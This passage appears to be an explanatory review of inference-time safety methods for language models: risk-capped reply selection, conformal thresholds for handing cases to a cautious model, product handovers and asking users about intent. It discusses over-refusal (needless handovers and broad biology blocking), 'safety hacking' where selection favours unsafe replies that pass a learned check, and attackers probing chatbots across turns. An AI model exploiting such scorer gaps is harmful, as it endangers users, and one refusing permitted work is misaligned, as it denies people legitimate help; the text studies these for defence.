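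So the gains on these questions are real, but their source is less clear. The game asks the model different questions than the baselines do and applies a different rule to the answers, and this test can't separate the effects of the two. Some of the baselines also look weak. GPT-OSS-20B is the most capable of the five models, yet picking its most likely answer scored 42.4%, below the 45.7% for LLaMA-2-7B. GPT-OSS-20B normally reasons before it answers, so ranking answers by its immediate probabilities may understate its ability.

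The first and published versions of the paper also word the SafetyBench risk question differently. In the first version, the question is whether an answer is "safe, ethical, and aligned with responsible AI principles". YES would then mean safe, but the formula treats YES as a sign of danger. In the published version, the question is whether the answer is harmful, yet every count of wins and losses is the same. Either the first version misprinted the question, or the results come from a question with the opposite meaning to the one the formula assumes. It would be worth checking the code before building on the SafetyBench result.

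On HHH, 26 of the 30 comparisons with baselines were within the noise. Of the other four, the game clearly won two on GPT-OSS-20B and clearly lost two on Llama-3.2-1B. Its two ties for first place are also doubtful. On LLaMA-2-7B, there were 27 questions that the game got right and the best baseline got wrong, and 31 where the reverse was true. On GPT-OSS-20B, the counts were 55 and 58. If these counts are correct, the baseline was slightly ahead on both models, and the game's first-place total falls from 14 to 12 out of 20.

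Most of the TruthfulQA gains are small too. With 662 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, and Nguyen and Tran-Thanh don't claim clear superiority on this test. The largest gain, on Llama-3.2-1B, came with the linear penalty, but the agent sent the fallback for 38% of the questions. BLEU scores the wording of a fallback as it would any other answer, so part of the gain may have come from declining to answer. With the sigmoid penalty, named as the default in the first version of the paper, the agent never sent the fallback and scored 43.7%, below all six baselines.

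The limit on risk made little difference on TruthfulQA. With the sigmoid penalty, raising *T* from 1 to 100, which effectively removes the limit, lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on Llama-3.2-1B and 0.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy depended almost entirely on the helpfulness question, which for this test is whether the answer is factually correct.

### Results on unsafe requests

SORRY-Bench is closer to a deployer's problem, because the selector has to avoid replies that would really help someone do harm. The game's results differed enormously from model to model:

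| Model doing the scoring | Fulfilment rate, safety game | Fulfilment rate, best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.1% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.7% | 30.4% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 14.2% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.3% | 0.9% |

Xie and colleagues' annotators marked 30.4% of all the replies as fulfilment, so picking one of the 16 at random would give the same rate. On the three middle models, even the best baseline was hardly better than that, because the baselines are designed to select correct answers, and a correct answer to an unsafe request can be the dangerous one. Beating the baselines on these models was therefore not a demanding test, though the game also did far better than a random pick.

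On Llama-3.2-1B, the game did worse than a random pick. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh put this down to poor calibration in very small models and suggest a stricter budget or better-calibrated scores. A deployer would need labelled replies to notice the problem, because every mixture would still pass the selector's budget check.

The GPT-OSS-20B result is more worrying. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks this model among the three safest of 32 open models. Its most likely reply was almost always a refusal, but using the game raised the fulfilment rate from 0.9% to 22.3%. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh argue that the baseline's refusals were uninformative, with an average quality of 0.95 against 1.64 for the game. For a deployer whose model already refuses well, the gain in quality may not justify the rise in fulfilment.

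The quality scale starts at 1, yet 13 of the 35 averages in this comparison are below 1, and the lowest is 0.74. Perhaps the software recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read the judge's rating. If so, at least 26% of the ratings behind the 0.74 average were zeros. Small differences in refusal quality mean little until somebody explains these figures.

### Three rules with the same scores

To test the selector separately from the scorer, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh gave three rules the same helpfulness scores and Llama-Guard risk scores for the SORRY-Bench replies. One rule picks the safest reply. Another discards every reply with an unsafe probability above 0.5 and picks the most helpful of the rest. The third is the safety game with *T* at −2. Safe choices are the requests for which humans had marked the rule's pick, or its most probable reply, as safe.

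| Rule | Fulfilment rate | Safe choices out of 440 | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest reply | 15.7% | 436 | 1.989 |
| Filter at 0.5 | 18.0% | 284 | 2.021 |
| Safety game | 15.5% | 419 | 2.107 |

In their summary for general readers, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh claim that the improvement comes from how the method chooses, not from better judgements of risk. The comparison above is the main support for this claim, but the figures are inconsistent.

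If a rule picks one reply per request, its fulfilment rate is the share of its picks that are unsafe. The safest-reply rule made 436 safe choices, which leaves four unsafe ones, so its fulfilment rate should be 0.9%, not 15.7%. If the count is right, this rule was far safer than the game, and the game's advantage was about a tenth of a point in refusal quality.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also tried filters with cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9. They write that even the strictest filter made only 338 safe choices, 81 fewer than the game's 419, and that no cut-off can reach the game's total. In their table, however, the strictest filter has 392 safe choices, 27 fewer than the game, and a fulfilment rate of 10.9%, lower than the game's 15.5%. The filter's two figures are consistent, since 392 safe choices out of 440 leave 48 unsafe ones, or 10.9%, but the figures for the other six cut-offs are not. At 0.5,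 for example, 284 safe choices leave 156 unsafe ones, or 35.5%, but the stated fulfilment rate is 18.0%.

If the table is right about the strictest filter, whether the game or the filter gives more safe replies depends on how the system chooses a reply from the mixture. If it always sends the most likely reply, the game gives 419 safe replies and the filter 392. If it draws at random, which is the published default, the game's fulfilment rate of 15.5% means about 372 safe replies on average, fewer than the filter. The strictest filter has no quality score, so the game's refusals may still be more informative.

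A filter also seems able to reach 419 safe choices. In the table, safe choices rose from 313 to 392 as the cut-off fell from 0.2 to 0.1, and the experiments did not include a lower cut-off. A filter strict enough to leave only the safest reply would match the safest-reply rule's 436.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh explain the filter's shortfall using 81 requests for which they say the strictest filter picked an unsafe reply. Humans had approved other replies to each of these requests, but the filter had discarded them because Llama-Guard scored them above 0.1. The number 81 doesn't match either version of the count, which would leave 102 or 48 requests without a safe choice. The explanation is also incomplete, because the filter could pick the unsafe replies only if Llama-Guard had wrongly scored them at 0.1 or less. Loosening the filter readmits the wrongly discarded replies, but it made safe choices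 rarer because it also let in more unsafe replies.

### Changing the risk budget

The sweep of the risk budget from −10 to 5 shows more clearly what the selector does:

| *T* | Fulfilment rate | Safe choices | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.9% | 436 | 1.982 |
| −5 | 1.1% | 436 | 2.005 |
| −2 | 15.5% | 419 | 2.107 |
| −1 | 27.2% | 365 | 2.060 |
| 0 | 39.7% | 262 | 1.950 |
| 1 | 50.3% | 170 | not reported |
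| 5 | 72.5% | 121 | not reported |

Every increase in the budget raised the fulfilment rate, so the budget works as a control. But with a budget of zero, the selector did worse than a random pick. Once the limit no longer restricts the choice, the selector selects for helpfulness, and on these requests the most helpful reply is often the harmful one.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prefer −2 because refusal quality peaks there. Refusal quality is 0.10 higher at −2 than at −5 on a three-point scale, but the agent gives real help with 14 more of every 100 unsafe requests. Few deployers would accept that trade. The most useful settings probably lie between −5 and −2, a range that was not tested in the sweep.

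### Random noise and consistent errors

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh ran their noise test five times at each level of error and averaged the results. Errors with a standard deviation of 2, which typically multiply or divide the estimated risk by about seven, left the fulfilment rate almost unchanged at 15.8% and cut safe choices from 419 to 381. With a standard deviation of 5, the rate rose to 23.3%. A standard deviation of 0.5 lowered the rate to 12.7%, below its level without noise, so the selector gained little from the fine differences between scores.

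Real scorers also make consistent errors, and choosing the most helpful reply can magnify them. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a system that samples *N* replies, discards those that fail a learned safety check, and sends the remaining reply with the highest quality score. They call it safety hacking when the chosen reply passes the check but is unsafe.

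As with reward hacking, a larger *N* makes this more likely. If 1% of a model's replies to a message are unsafe but pass the check and outscore every safe reply, the system sends one of them 15% of the time with 16 samples, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the average errors of both scorers are. The risk depends on whether the unsafe replies that pass the check tend to get the highest quality scores.

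The safety game also tends to pick replies whose risk the scorer has underrated. Because SORRY-Bench has 16 fixed replies per request, it couldn't be used to show whether this problem grows with the size of the pool. Wachi and colleagues analyse one remedy, keeping the final choice close to a random pick from the replies that passed. This limits how much the selection can magnify the scorer's mistakes but doesn't correct them.

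### Everyday requests

A selector tuned on unsafe requests might refuse too much in ordinary use. To check this, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh took 50 harmless requests from AlpacaEval, the benchmark of everyday tasks, and added 50 borderline ones on medical, financial, security and legal matters. None was an attempt to trick the model. GPT-OSS-20B wrote four candidates for each request under the four instructions described earlier. The score is the win rate against a reference reply, as judged by another model.

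| Rule | Win rate, harmless | Win rate, borderline | Average unsafe probability, borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most helpful candidate | 97% | 98% | 0.040 |
| Filter at 0.1 | 95% | 96% | 0.021 |
| Safety game, *T* = −2 | 93% | 97% | 0.031 |

On 50 requests, the difference between 93% and 97% is two wins, so the test shows only that the game didn't make the replies much worse. On borderline requests, the game's win rate was one point above the filter's, which is half a win, and Llama-Guard rated the game's replies somewhat riskier.

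The game sent the fallback for three of the hundred requests. All three fallbacks were unnecessary, because picking the most helpful candidate produced a real answer each time. Neither of the other rules sent any fallbacks. With so few requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. At 3%, a service handling 10,000 such messages a day would send 300 unnecessary fallbacks daily.

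The low number of refusals is surprising because, with *T* at −2, the selector can answer only if at least one candidate has less than about a seventh of the fallback's estimated risk. If the software followed the published algorithm, Llama-Guard must have rated the fallback, a polite refusal, at least seven times as risky as some ordinary answer on 97 of the 100 requests. The paper doesn't give the fallback's scores, and a deployer with a different fallback or scorer could see many more refusals at the same budget.

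### From fixed menus to live conversation

The experiments mostly show how well small open models can choose from a fixed set of answers. Picking the safe option on SafetyBench tests whether a model recognises danger, which *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) distinguishes from acting on that knowledge while writing a reply. *SafetyBench* (2023) offers evidence that models that do well on its questions also tend to write safer text. But *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) cites research showing that models can behave differently when choosing an option than when writing freely, and that the order and labels of the options can change their choice.

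The SORRY-Bench menus are also more varied than a live service's would be. Their 16 replies came from many models, so a selector nearly always had both refusals and harmful answers to choose from. A service that samples one careful model might get 16 versions of the same refusal, in which case the selection rule would hardly matter. AlpacaEval is the only test that used full-length replies generated for the experiment, and it covered one open model and 100 single messages.

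None of the experiments used a closed commercial model, so they don't show how the game would perform on one. A deployer considering the game for such a model should test it alongside a strict filter and the model's ordinary reply.

No independent replication of the results seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though researchers have kept working on similar methods. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) also uses a linear program to choose a mixture of sampled replies from a black-box model, but sets no risk limit. A preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer one reply to the other in each pair, and the program finds the mixture that does best against its strongest rival. A mixture can be necessary because group preferences may run in a circle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The method clearly improved on the original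 model on three sets of preference data, and on one of them, a summarising task, it matched a fine-tuned model. This is some evidence that linear programs over sampled replies can work, but it doesn't bear on safety.

Chittepu and colleagues' method is closer to the safety game because it limits expected harm. It uses a small sample of messages to set one penalty for harm, then applies that penalty to every message, so it limits average harm across all users rather than harm on each message. Chittepu and colleagues found that best-of-*N* with this penalty balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods they tried that leave the model unchanged, and came close to methods that retrain it. A deployer could build the best-of-*N* version with text-only access and two separate scorers, so it would be a natural comparison for the safety game in future tests.

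## Handing doubtful cases to a more cautious model

A deployer can let a helpful model answer the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a more cautious model or a person. To separate the two, the deployer can decide how often the whole system may do harm, then use past cases to find a threshold that keeps harm within that limit. The safety game instead caps the estimated risk of each message.

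### Setting a threshold from past cases

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes how to choose such a threshold with a guarantee that holds for any model, even with few past cases.

Suppose a health service has a helpful model draft a reply to every message. A classifier gives each draft a safety score from 0 to 1, and a nurse takes over whenever the score is below a threshold τ. The service collects past messages and asks reviewers to mark each draft as harmful or harmless. At a given threshold, a past case has a loss of 1 if the system would have sent a harmful draft, and 0 otherwise. This assumes that the nurse's replies are harmless. A harmful draft with a score of 0.7 has a loss of 1 at a threshold of 0.6 and a loss of 0 at 0.8. The guarantee depends on the fact that raising the threshold can lower a loss but never increase it.

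With *n* past cases and a target α for the average loss, the service uses the lowest threshold for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × average loss + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 500 cases and α = 0.10, the average loss may be at most 0.098, so the system may send harmful drafts in at most 49 of the 500 cases. The rule then guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.10 on the next message.

We can see why by adding the next message to the 500 past ones. Its loss is still unknown, so the rule uses 1, the highest possible loss. If the average over all 501 is still within α, the threshold is at least as strict as the one the service would have chosen if it had known all 501 losses. The threshold chosen with full knowledge keeps the average over the 501 cases within α. If the new message resembles the past ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 501, so its expected loss under that threshold is within α too.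 The threshold actually used is at least as strict, so it cannot raise the expected loss.

The second term in the rule makes it stricter when there is little data. With 50 cases and the same target, the service may accept four failures, or 8%. With nine cases it may accept no failures, and with fewer than nine no threshold passes, so the nurse has to answer everything. A target of one harmful reply in 1,000 requires at least 999 labelled cases without a failure. Few deployers will have enough data for the rarest and worst harms.

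### How Conformal Arbitrage chooses a reply

Overman and Bayati use this rule to set the threshold in Conformal Arbitrage, which has two scorers. The main model rates how helpful each candidate is, and a guardian rates how safe it is. The guardian can be another model, a fixed rule or a person. For each message:

1. The main model gives every candidate a helpfulness score.
2. The software keeps the candidates whose scores are within a margin τ of the highest.
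3. If only one candidate remains, the system sends it. Otherwise, the guardian picks the safest of those that remain.

Both models can write their scores as ordinary text, so the method doesn't need token probabilities. Beyond producing the candidates, it takes at most one call to each model.

Here are some invented scores for the question about a strong chemical reaction:

| Reply | Helpfulness (main model) | Safety (guardian) |
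|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Balanced answer | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fallback | 0.10 | 1.00 |

With a margin of 0.10, only the detailed answer remains, and the system sends it without consulting the guardian. With a margin of 0.20, the detailed and balanced answers remain, and the guardian picks the balanced one. With a margin of 0.80, all three remain, and the guardian picks the fallback.

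The loss is the guardian's highest score among all the candidates minus its highest score among those that remain. In the example, the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.1 to 0 as the margin widens. Since a wider margin never raises the loss, the deployer can use the rule above to set the margin from past cases.

As with the safety game's cap, the guarantee covers only the harm that shows up in the scores, which here come from the guardian.

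The method also uses an odd test for doubtful cases. It sends a case to the guardian when the main model scores no response well above the others, whether or not the top response is dangerous. If instructions for making a poison score 0.95 for helpfulness and a refusal scores 0.05, the case goes to the guardian only if the margin is at least 0.90. When the past data contain many such cases, the rule widens the margin for every message, so the guardian can also replace good answers to harmless questions with the fallback.

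Overman and Bayati prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, no other threshold on the gap between the top two helpfulness scores can beat the chosen one by more than an amount proportional to 1/*n* within the same loss limit. But the proof doesn't cover rules that use risk directly, such as the health service's.

### Results on safety and on cost

PKU-SafeRLHF is a set of about 90,000 messages with two replies each. Human annotators marked which reply was more helpful and which was safer, and rated the severity of any safety violation from 0 to 3. Overman and Bayati kept the 3,552 cases in which the replies had different severity ratings and the more helpful one was less safe.

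GPT-4.1 was the main model, told to score helpfulness and ignore safety. The guardian was a rule that picked the reply that people had rated less severe. In each of 30 trials, the margin was set on 500 cases and tested on another 500. Excess severity is how much worse the chosen reply's rating was than the safer reply's. The baseline is random routing, which sends messages to the main model or the guardian by chance and reaches the same average severity.

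| Target (α) | Average excess severity | More helpful reply chosen | Lead over random routing | Cases sent to the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model only | 0.676 | 51.9% | – | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.571 | 47.5% | 1.2 points | 19.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.482 | 44.3% | 2.8 points | 35.6% |
| 0.40 | 0.379 | 39.3% | 3.3 points | 51.8% |
| 0.30 | 0.245 | 32.5% | 3.7 points | 71.7% |
| 0.20 | 0.161 | 27.0% | 2.8 points | 82.2% |
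| 0.10 | 0.080 | 21.4% | 1.5 points | 91.8% |
| Guardian only | 0 | 15.6% | – | 100% |

Conformal Arbitrage beat random routing at all six targets and kept average severity within each one, but its leads were small. At the strictest target, the guardian decided more than nine in ten cases. Overman and Bayati's table shows that the system was about 1.4 times as helpful there as the guardian alone, though their text says it was more than twice as helpful.

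GPT-4.1 on its own chose the more helpful reply in only 51.9% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Its helpfulness scores were therefore nearly useless on these pairs, and a better scorer might give the method a larger lead. But the test may also overstate the lead, because the guardian had human ratings of the replies it was choosing between. A deployer has no such ratings for a new message, and a guardian that has to judge for itself will make mistakes.

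The rule also has a small error. Its 1/(*n* + 1) term should be 3/(*n* + 1), because the numerator is the largest possible loss, which is 3 on this severity scale. The correction lowers the permitted average at the strictest target from 0.098 to 0.094. The measured averages are low enough that this hardly matters here, but a deployer who scores harm from 0 to 100 would have to use 100 as the numerator or rescale the scores.

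The TruthfulQA experiment used the same method to save money. The main model was the cheap GPT-4.1 nano, the guardian was the full GPT-4.1, and the loss was the drop in accuracy compared with always using the guardian. Each of the 684 questions had four answer choices, one of them correct. As α fell from 0.25 to 0.05, accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. Overman and Bayati report that the cost rose 2.6-fold, but the costs in their table, $0.188 and $0.521 per thousand questions, amount to a 2.8-fold rise. The guardian alone scored 83% at $0.620 per thousand.

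At α = 0.25, Conformal Arbitrage did 1.1 points worse than random routing at the same cost, but at the other four targets it did 1.6 to 3.1 points better. One problem at loose targets is that a narrow margin can discard the correct answer before it reaches the guardian. When Overman and Bayati let the guardian choose from all four answers, accuracy at α = 0.25 rose from 62% to 69%, and the method beat random routing at every target.

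A better main model helped much more. GPT-4.1 mini scored 77% alone. When the guardian took 41% of the questions, the pair was as accurate as the guardian alone, at 61% of the cost. This is the paper's most encouraging result for a deployer who mainly wants to save money.

### A stronger guarantee from Trust or Escalate

Conformal risk control guarantees a certain loss on average over all the sets of past cases the deployer might have collected, but the deployer has only one. If that set happens to contain unusually easy cases, the threshold will be too loose for as long as the deployer uses it. With 500 cases and a true failure rate of 10%, the observed rate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so a system set to fail 10% of the time could easily fail 11% or 12% of the time.

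Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, avoid most of this problem by leaving a margin for bad luck. Their system judges which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A cheap model judges first, and if its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to a stronger model. If the strongest model is not confident either, the system gives no verdict.

To set a threshold, the software starts with the strictest value and loosens it in steps. At each step, it uses the past cases to compute an upper limit on the true error rate, one that will be too low at most 10% of the time. It stops before that limit exceeds the target error rate. If a model judged all 500 past cases and the target was 10%, the model could make only about 40 errors, compared with 49 under conformal risk control. In return, the deployer can be 90% sure that the threshold meets the target.

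Jung and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on a set of real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement with people. Their system met the target in 91% of trials and gave a verdict on 63% of pairs. GPT-4, the most expensive judge, supplied 17.5% of those verdicts. They also tried GPT-4 alone, using the loosest threshold that met the target on the past cases, without allowing for chance. That version met the target on new cases in only 54% of trials.

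The two methods also count errors differently. Jung and colleagues limit the error rate among the cases a model decides, while the health service's rule limits harmful replies as a share of all messages. Suppose the nurse takes 90% of the messages, the model answers the rest, and half of the model's replies are harmful. The overall rate is 5%, which meets a 10% target, but half of the messages the model answers get a harmful reply.

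*Trust or Escalate*, however, requires more from the interface, because it needs token probabilities. To measure confidence, it shows a judge several sets of example preferences, each representing a different human annotator, and averages the probabilities the judge gives to its verdict. With five simulated annotators, the system cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per pair. With one, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still met the target in 90% of trials.

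The pairs the system declined to judge were also harder for people. Human annotators agreed with one another 82% of the time on those pairs and 90% on the rest. A deployer who passes such cases to human reviewers can therefore expect some disagreement among them.

### When the guarantee fails

Both methods assume that future cases are like past ones. Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, which means that the past messages and the next one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. A new school term, a news story or an advertising campaign can break this condition.

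If 5% of the traffic is of a new kind and the rest is as before, the expected loss can rise by at most 0.05, because the loss on each new message is at most 1. With a target of 0.10, the expected loss therefore stays at or below 0.15. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to restore the guarantee when only the mix of messages has changed, by giving more weight to past cases of the kinds that have become more common. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to other data that are not exchangeable.

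Some changes do little harm in practice. For example, Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on replies from one group of chatbots and tested them on replies from others. The system still met its targets more than 90% of the time, though it gave slightly fewer verdicts. But a change in the deployer's own model can alter the drafts, the scores and the relation between them all at once, so the deployer should label new cases and set the threshold again.

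Attackers are a harder problem, because they choose their messages after seeing how the system behaves. A deployer can reword every past case in several ways and count the worst result for each case. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee then covers those rewordings, but it doesn't cover attacks the deployer didn't include.

Even when the condition holds, the limit applies only to the average loss over messages and guarantees nothing for any particular user. The system can meet it while failing completely on an uncommon topic. If 5% of messages concern overdoses and the system gives a harmful reply to every one, those replies add 0.05 to the average loss, which a target of 0.10 allows. Worse, if only 1% of all messages are dangerous requests, the system can meet the same target even if it complies with all of them.

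So a deployer should set separate limits for dangerous requests and for each sensitive topic. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method calculates a threshold for each limit and uses the strictest. Each topic then needs enough labelled cases of its own. For example, a 1% limit on harmful replies about overdoses requires at least 99 labelled overdose cases with no failures.

None of these limits restricts the number of needless handovers, so the deployer has to count those separately.

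### Setting the safety game's budget from data

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tune the risk budget *T* on a small sample for each task. They contrast their limit on each message with thresholds set for a whole population of messages, but a deployer can combine the two by using conformal risk control to choose *T*.

People first label every candidate for a set of past messages as harmful or harmless. The software then solves the linear program for each message at a range of budgets. The loss at each budget is the total probability the mixture gives to harmful candidates. The deployer uses the largest budget for which the average loss passes the rule. The range should also include a setting that always sends the fallback, in case every budget fails.

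However, tightening the budget can occasionally make a reply more dangerous. If the scorer gives a harmful candidate a very low risk score, a tighter budget may rule out a harmless candidate with a higher score and lead the selector to choose the harmful one. The loss then rises when it should fall, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the basic rule can fail badly in such cases.

Their repair gives each past message the highest loss it has at the chosen budget or any tighter one. This restores the guarantee but makes the budget stricter when the losses fluctuate widely. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a less cautious one that corrects only the average loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues had proved that the less cautious version works as the number of cases grows without limit, but not for a fixed number. *Conformal Risk Control for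 Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead proves a guarantee for stable methods, meaning roughly that one extra case has little effect on the result.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested several budgets on SORRY-Bench, the set of unsafe requests, and their results provide enough data for a trial run. With 440 requests and α = 0.10, the average loss may be at most 9.8%. The average loss here is the fulfilment rate, which was 1.1% at *T* = −5 and 15.5% at *T* = −2, so −5 is the largest tested budget that passes. With α = 0.20, the limit rises to 19.8% and the largest passing budget is −2, since the rate at −1 was 27.2%.

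The repair wouldn't change either choice. A message's highest loss can't exceed the sum of its losses at the budgets in question, and those sums average only 2.0% for −5 and 17.5% for −2.

Choosing the budget this way lets the deployer claim that, on average, at most 10% of requests like these will get real help, and a regulator or customer can test that claim. It applies only to requests and candidates like those in the sample, and the deployer still has to pay for the labels.

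### Handovers in deployed products

Laboratories already pass some conversations from one model to another. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) reported that the router was in use by October. By then, OpenAI was sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant when users had selected a non-reasoning model, so that they would get a helpful reply sooner.

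Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screen for risky requests in areas such as hacking and biology. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. The second model is safer mainly because it has less knowledge of how to do dangerous things. At launch, Anthropic said that handovers happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

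Many of those catches were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably harmless but hands over anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Later that month, after researchers found a way around the safeguards, it added a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

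Biology users were affected most, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut biology handovers by about 85% in its tests. It says some false alarms are inevitable, and professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to the weaker model. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety, or by how much.

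Needless handovers are hard to avoid when real misuse is rare. If one session in a thousand contained a harmful request and the classifiers fired in 5% of sessions, at least 98% of the flagged sessions would be harmless. A deployer can still make each handover less annoying. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users of its apps see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and they can switch back or turn off automatic switching. Switching back may not help, because the flagged message is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

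The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else in the model's input. A customer-service agent could therefore lose its main model because of a document the user never opened. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that automatic switching is off by default for companies that use the API. Until the deployer sets up a second model, a blocked request returns only a stop reason, and the deployer's software has to supply a message for the user.

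## Uncertain intent and conversations of many turns

When an agent is unsure whether a message is safe to answer, it often needs to know why the user is asking. It can ask the user instead of passing the case to a more cautious model. Asking takes little effort, but a user who intends harm can lie about their purpose.

### Reading intent from a message

Game theorists call this situation a signalling game. In the version described in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), one player, the sender, has a randomly assigned type that only the sender can see. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver sees it and chooses an action. In a conversation with an agent, the user is the sender, whose type is either honest or harmful, and the agent is the receiver.

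Let *r* be the benefit of answering an honest user, *k* the damage from answering a harmful one, and *p* the probability that the sender of this message is harmful. Declining is worth nothing. Solving the earlier comparison of benefit and damage for *p* shows that answering beats declining when

*p* < *r*/(*r* + *k*).

With *r* = 1 and *k* = 9, the agent should answer as long as *p* is below 10%.

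The wording of a message can change *p*. Suppose 1% of users are harmful, and half of them use a blunt wording that only 2% of honest users choose. About 20% of the people who send the blunt version are harmful, so an agent with a 10% threshold should decline it. But harmful users then have a reason to copy the ordinary wording. Once they all do, the agent answers them, and the only users it declines for blunt wording are honest.

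When honest and harmful users send the same message, which game theorists call pooling, the agent can't infer anything about their intent from the wording. Messages reliably distinguish the two only if harmful users would lose something by copying honest ones, and they lose nothing by copying a sentence.

### When a question pays

Suppose a clarifying question costs *c* in time and annoyance. Honest users give a satisfactory reply with probability *a*. Harmful users manage it with probability *l*, by lying. If the agent answers everyone whose reply is satisfactory and declines the rest, asking is worth

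(1 − *p*)*ar* − *plk* − *c*.

Take *r* = 1, *k* = 9, *a* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.05. If 5% of senders are harmful, answering straight away is worth 0.50. Asking is worth 0.72 if 30% of the harmful users lie successfully. The range in which asking is the best of the three choices depends heavily on the liars:

| Harmful users who lie successfully | Asking is best when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% and 95% |
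| 30% | 1.6% and 25% |
| 60% | 2.7% and 14% |
| 90% | never |

The range disappears once about 89% of harmful users can lie successfully. If all of them can, the question stops none of them and only wastes honest people's time. A satisfactory reply then slightly raises the probability of harm, from 5% to 5.2%, because a few honest users have given up and no harmful ones have.

A clarifying question is harder to defeat by lying when the reply determines which answer the user gets, not just whether they get one. If the agent asks what a chemistry experiment is for, and the user says it is for a rainy afternoon with a six-year-old, the agent can suggest baking soda and vinegar. A poisoner who tells the same story gets the same harmless suggestion. A nurse's question about a lethal dose is harder to handle, because the honest user and the harmful one want the same number, and anyone can type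 "I'm a nurse". In that case the deployer needs a signal that is hard to fake, such as a hospital login.

A deployer can also give a partial answer instead of asking. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares partial answers with four other kinds of reply in its study of how users perceive guardrails. Suppose a partial answer gives honest users 70% of the benefit of a full answer and does 5% of the damage. If 30% of harmful users lie successfully, asking is now best only when *p* is between 1.6% and 8%, and the partial answer is best from 8% to 61%. So a deployer who has a good partial answer available should ask much less often.

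### A medical chatbot that asks

*Balancing Safety and Information Disclosure in Medical Chatbots* (Bimaj, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Padua, added this three-way choice to an open-source clinical chatbot that runs on GPT-4. A scorer estimates the probability that a message comes from an attacker. The chatbot answers if the probability is below 0.39 (Allow), asks a question if it is from 0.39 up to 0.79 (Clarify), and declines if it is 0.79 or higher (Restrict). On the third attempt, the chatbot must answer or decline without asking again. The thesis gives the cut-off for that decision as 0.65 in some places and 0.39 in another.

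These cut-offs come from setting *r* = 2, *k* = 1 and *c* = 0.05, which makes the benefit of helping an honest user twice as large as the harm of helping an attacker. That seems very generous for medical advice, because the chatbot gives a full answer even when it estimates a 38% chance that the user is an attacker. With *r* = 1 and *k* = 9, the same estimate would be almost four times the threshold for answering.

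The formula for asking also has a mistake. The intended reward for a first question is 70% of what the chatbot would receive if it knew the user's type, and for a second question it is 20%. But the printed formula swaps *r* and *k*, so it multiplies the honest users' share by the value of stopping an attacker. With this formula, a first question beats declining even when the user is certainly an attacker. The thesis reaches an upper cut-off only by comparing declining with the weaker second question. With *r* and *k* in the right places, a first question is best between about 0.28 and 0.91.

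Either way, the 70% has to account for every successful lie, and it is an illustrative figure, not a measurement.

To train the scorer, Bimaj had ChatGPT rate 2,000 messages from 0 (honest) to 1 (attacker-like), and held back 400 of them for testing. The scorer recognised 47 of the 83 attacker-like messages, or 57%. The other figures imply that at most 10 of the 36 it missed went into the honest class. The remaining 26 or more would have led to a question, so the middle option caught most of these misses, at least for one turn. However, the test measures agreement with ChatGPT's ratings, and nobody knows what the senders really intended.

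The scorer classified 53% of the full collection of about 10,000 messages as Clarify. Few patients would tolerate a service that responded to about half of their messages by asking for clarification.

Bimaj also points out that questions help attackers learn. Someone can open with a mild request, see how the chatbot reacts, and adjust the next one. The thesis illustrates this with simulated behaviour over three rounds but did not test the chatbot against real attackers.

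### Getting a model to ask

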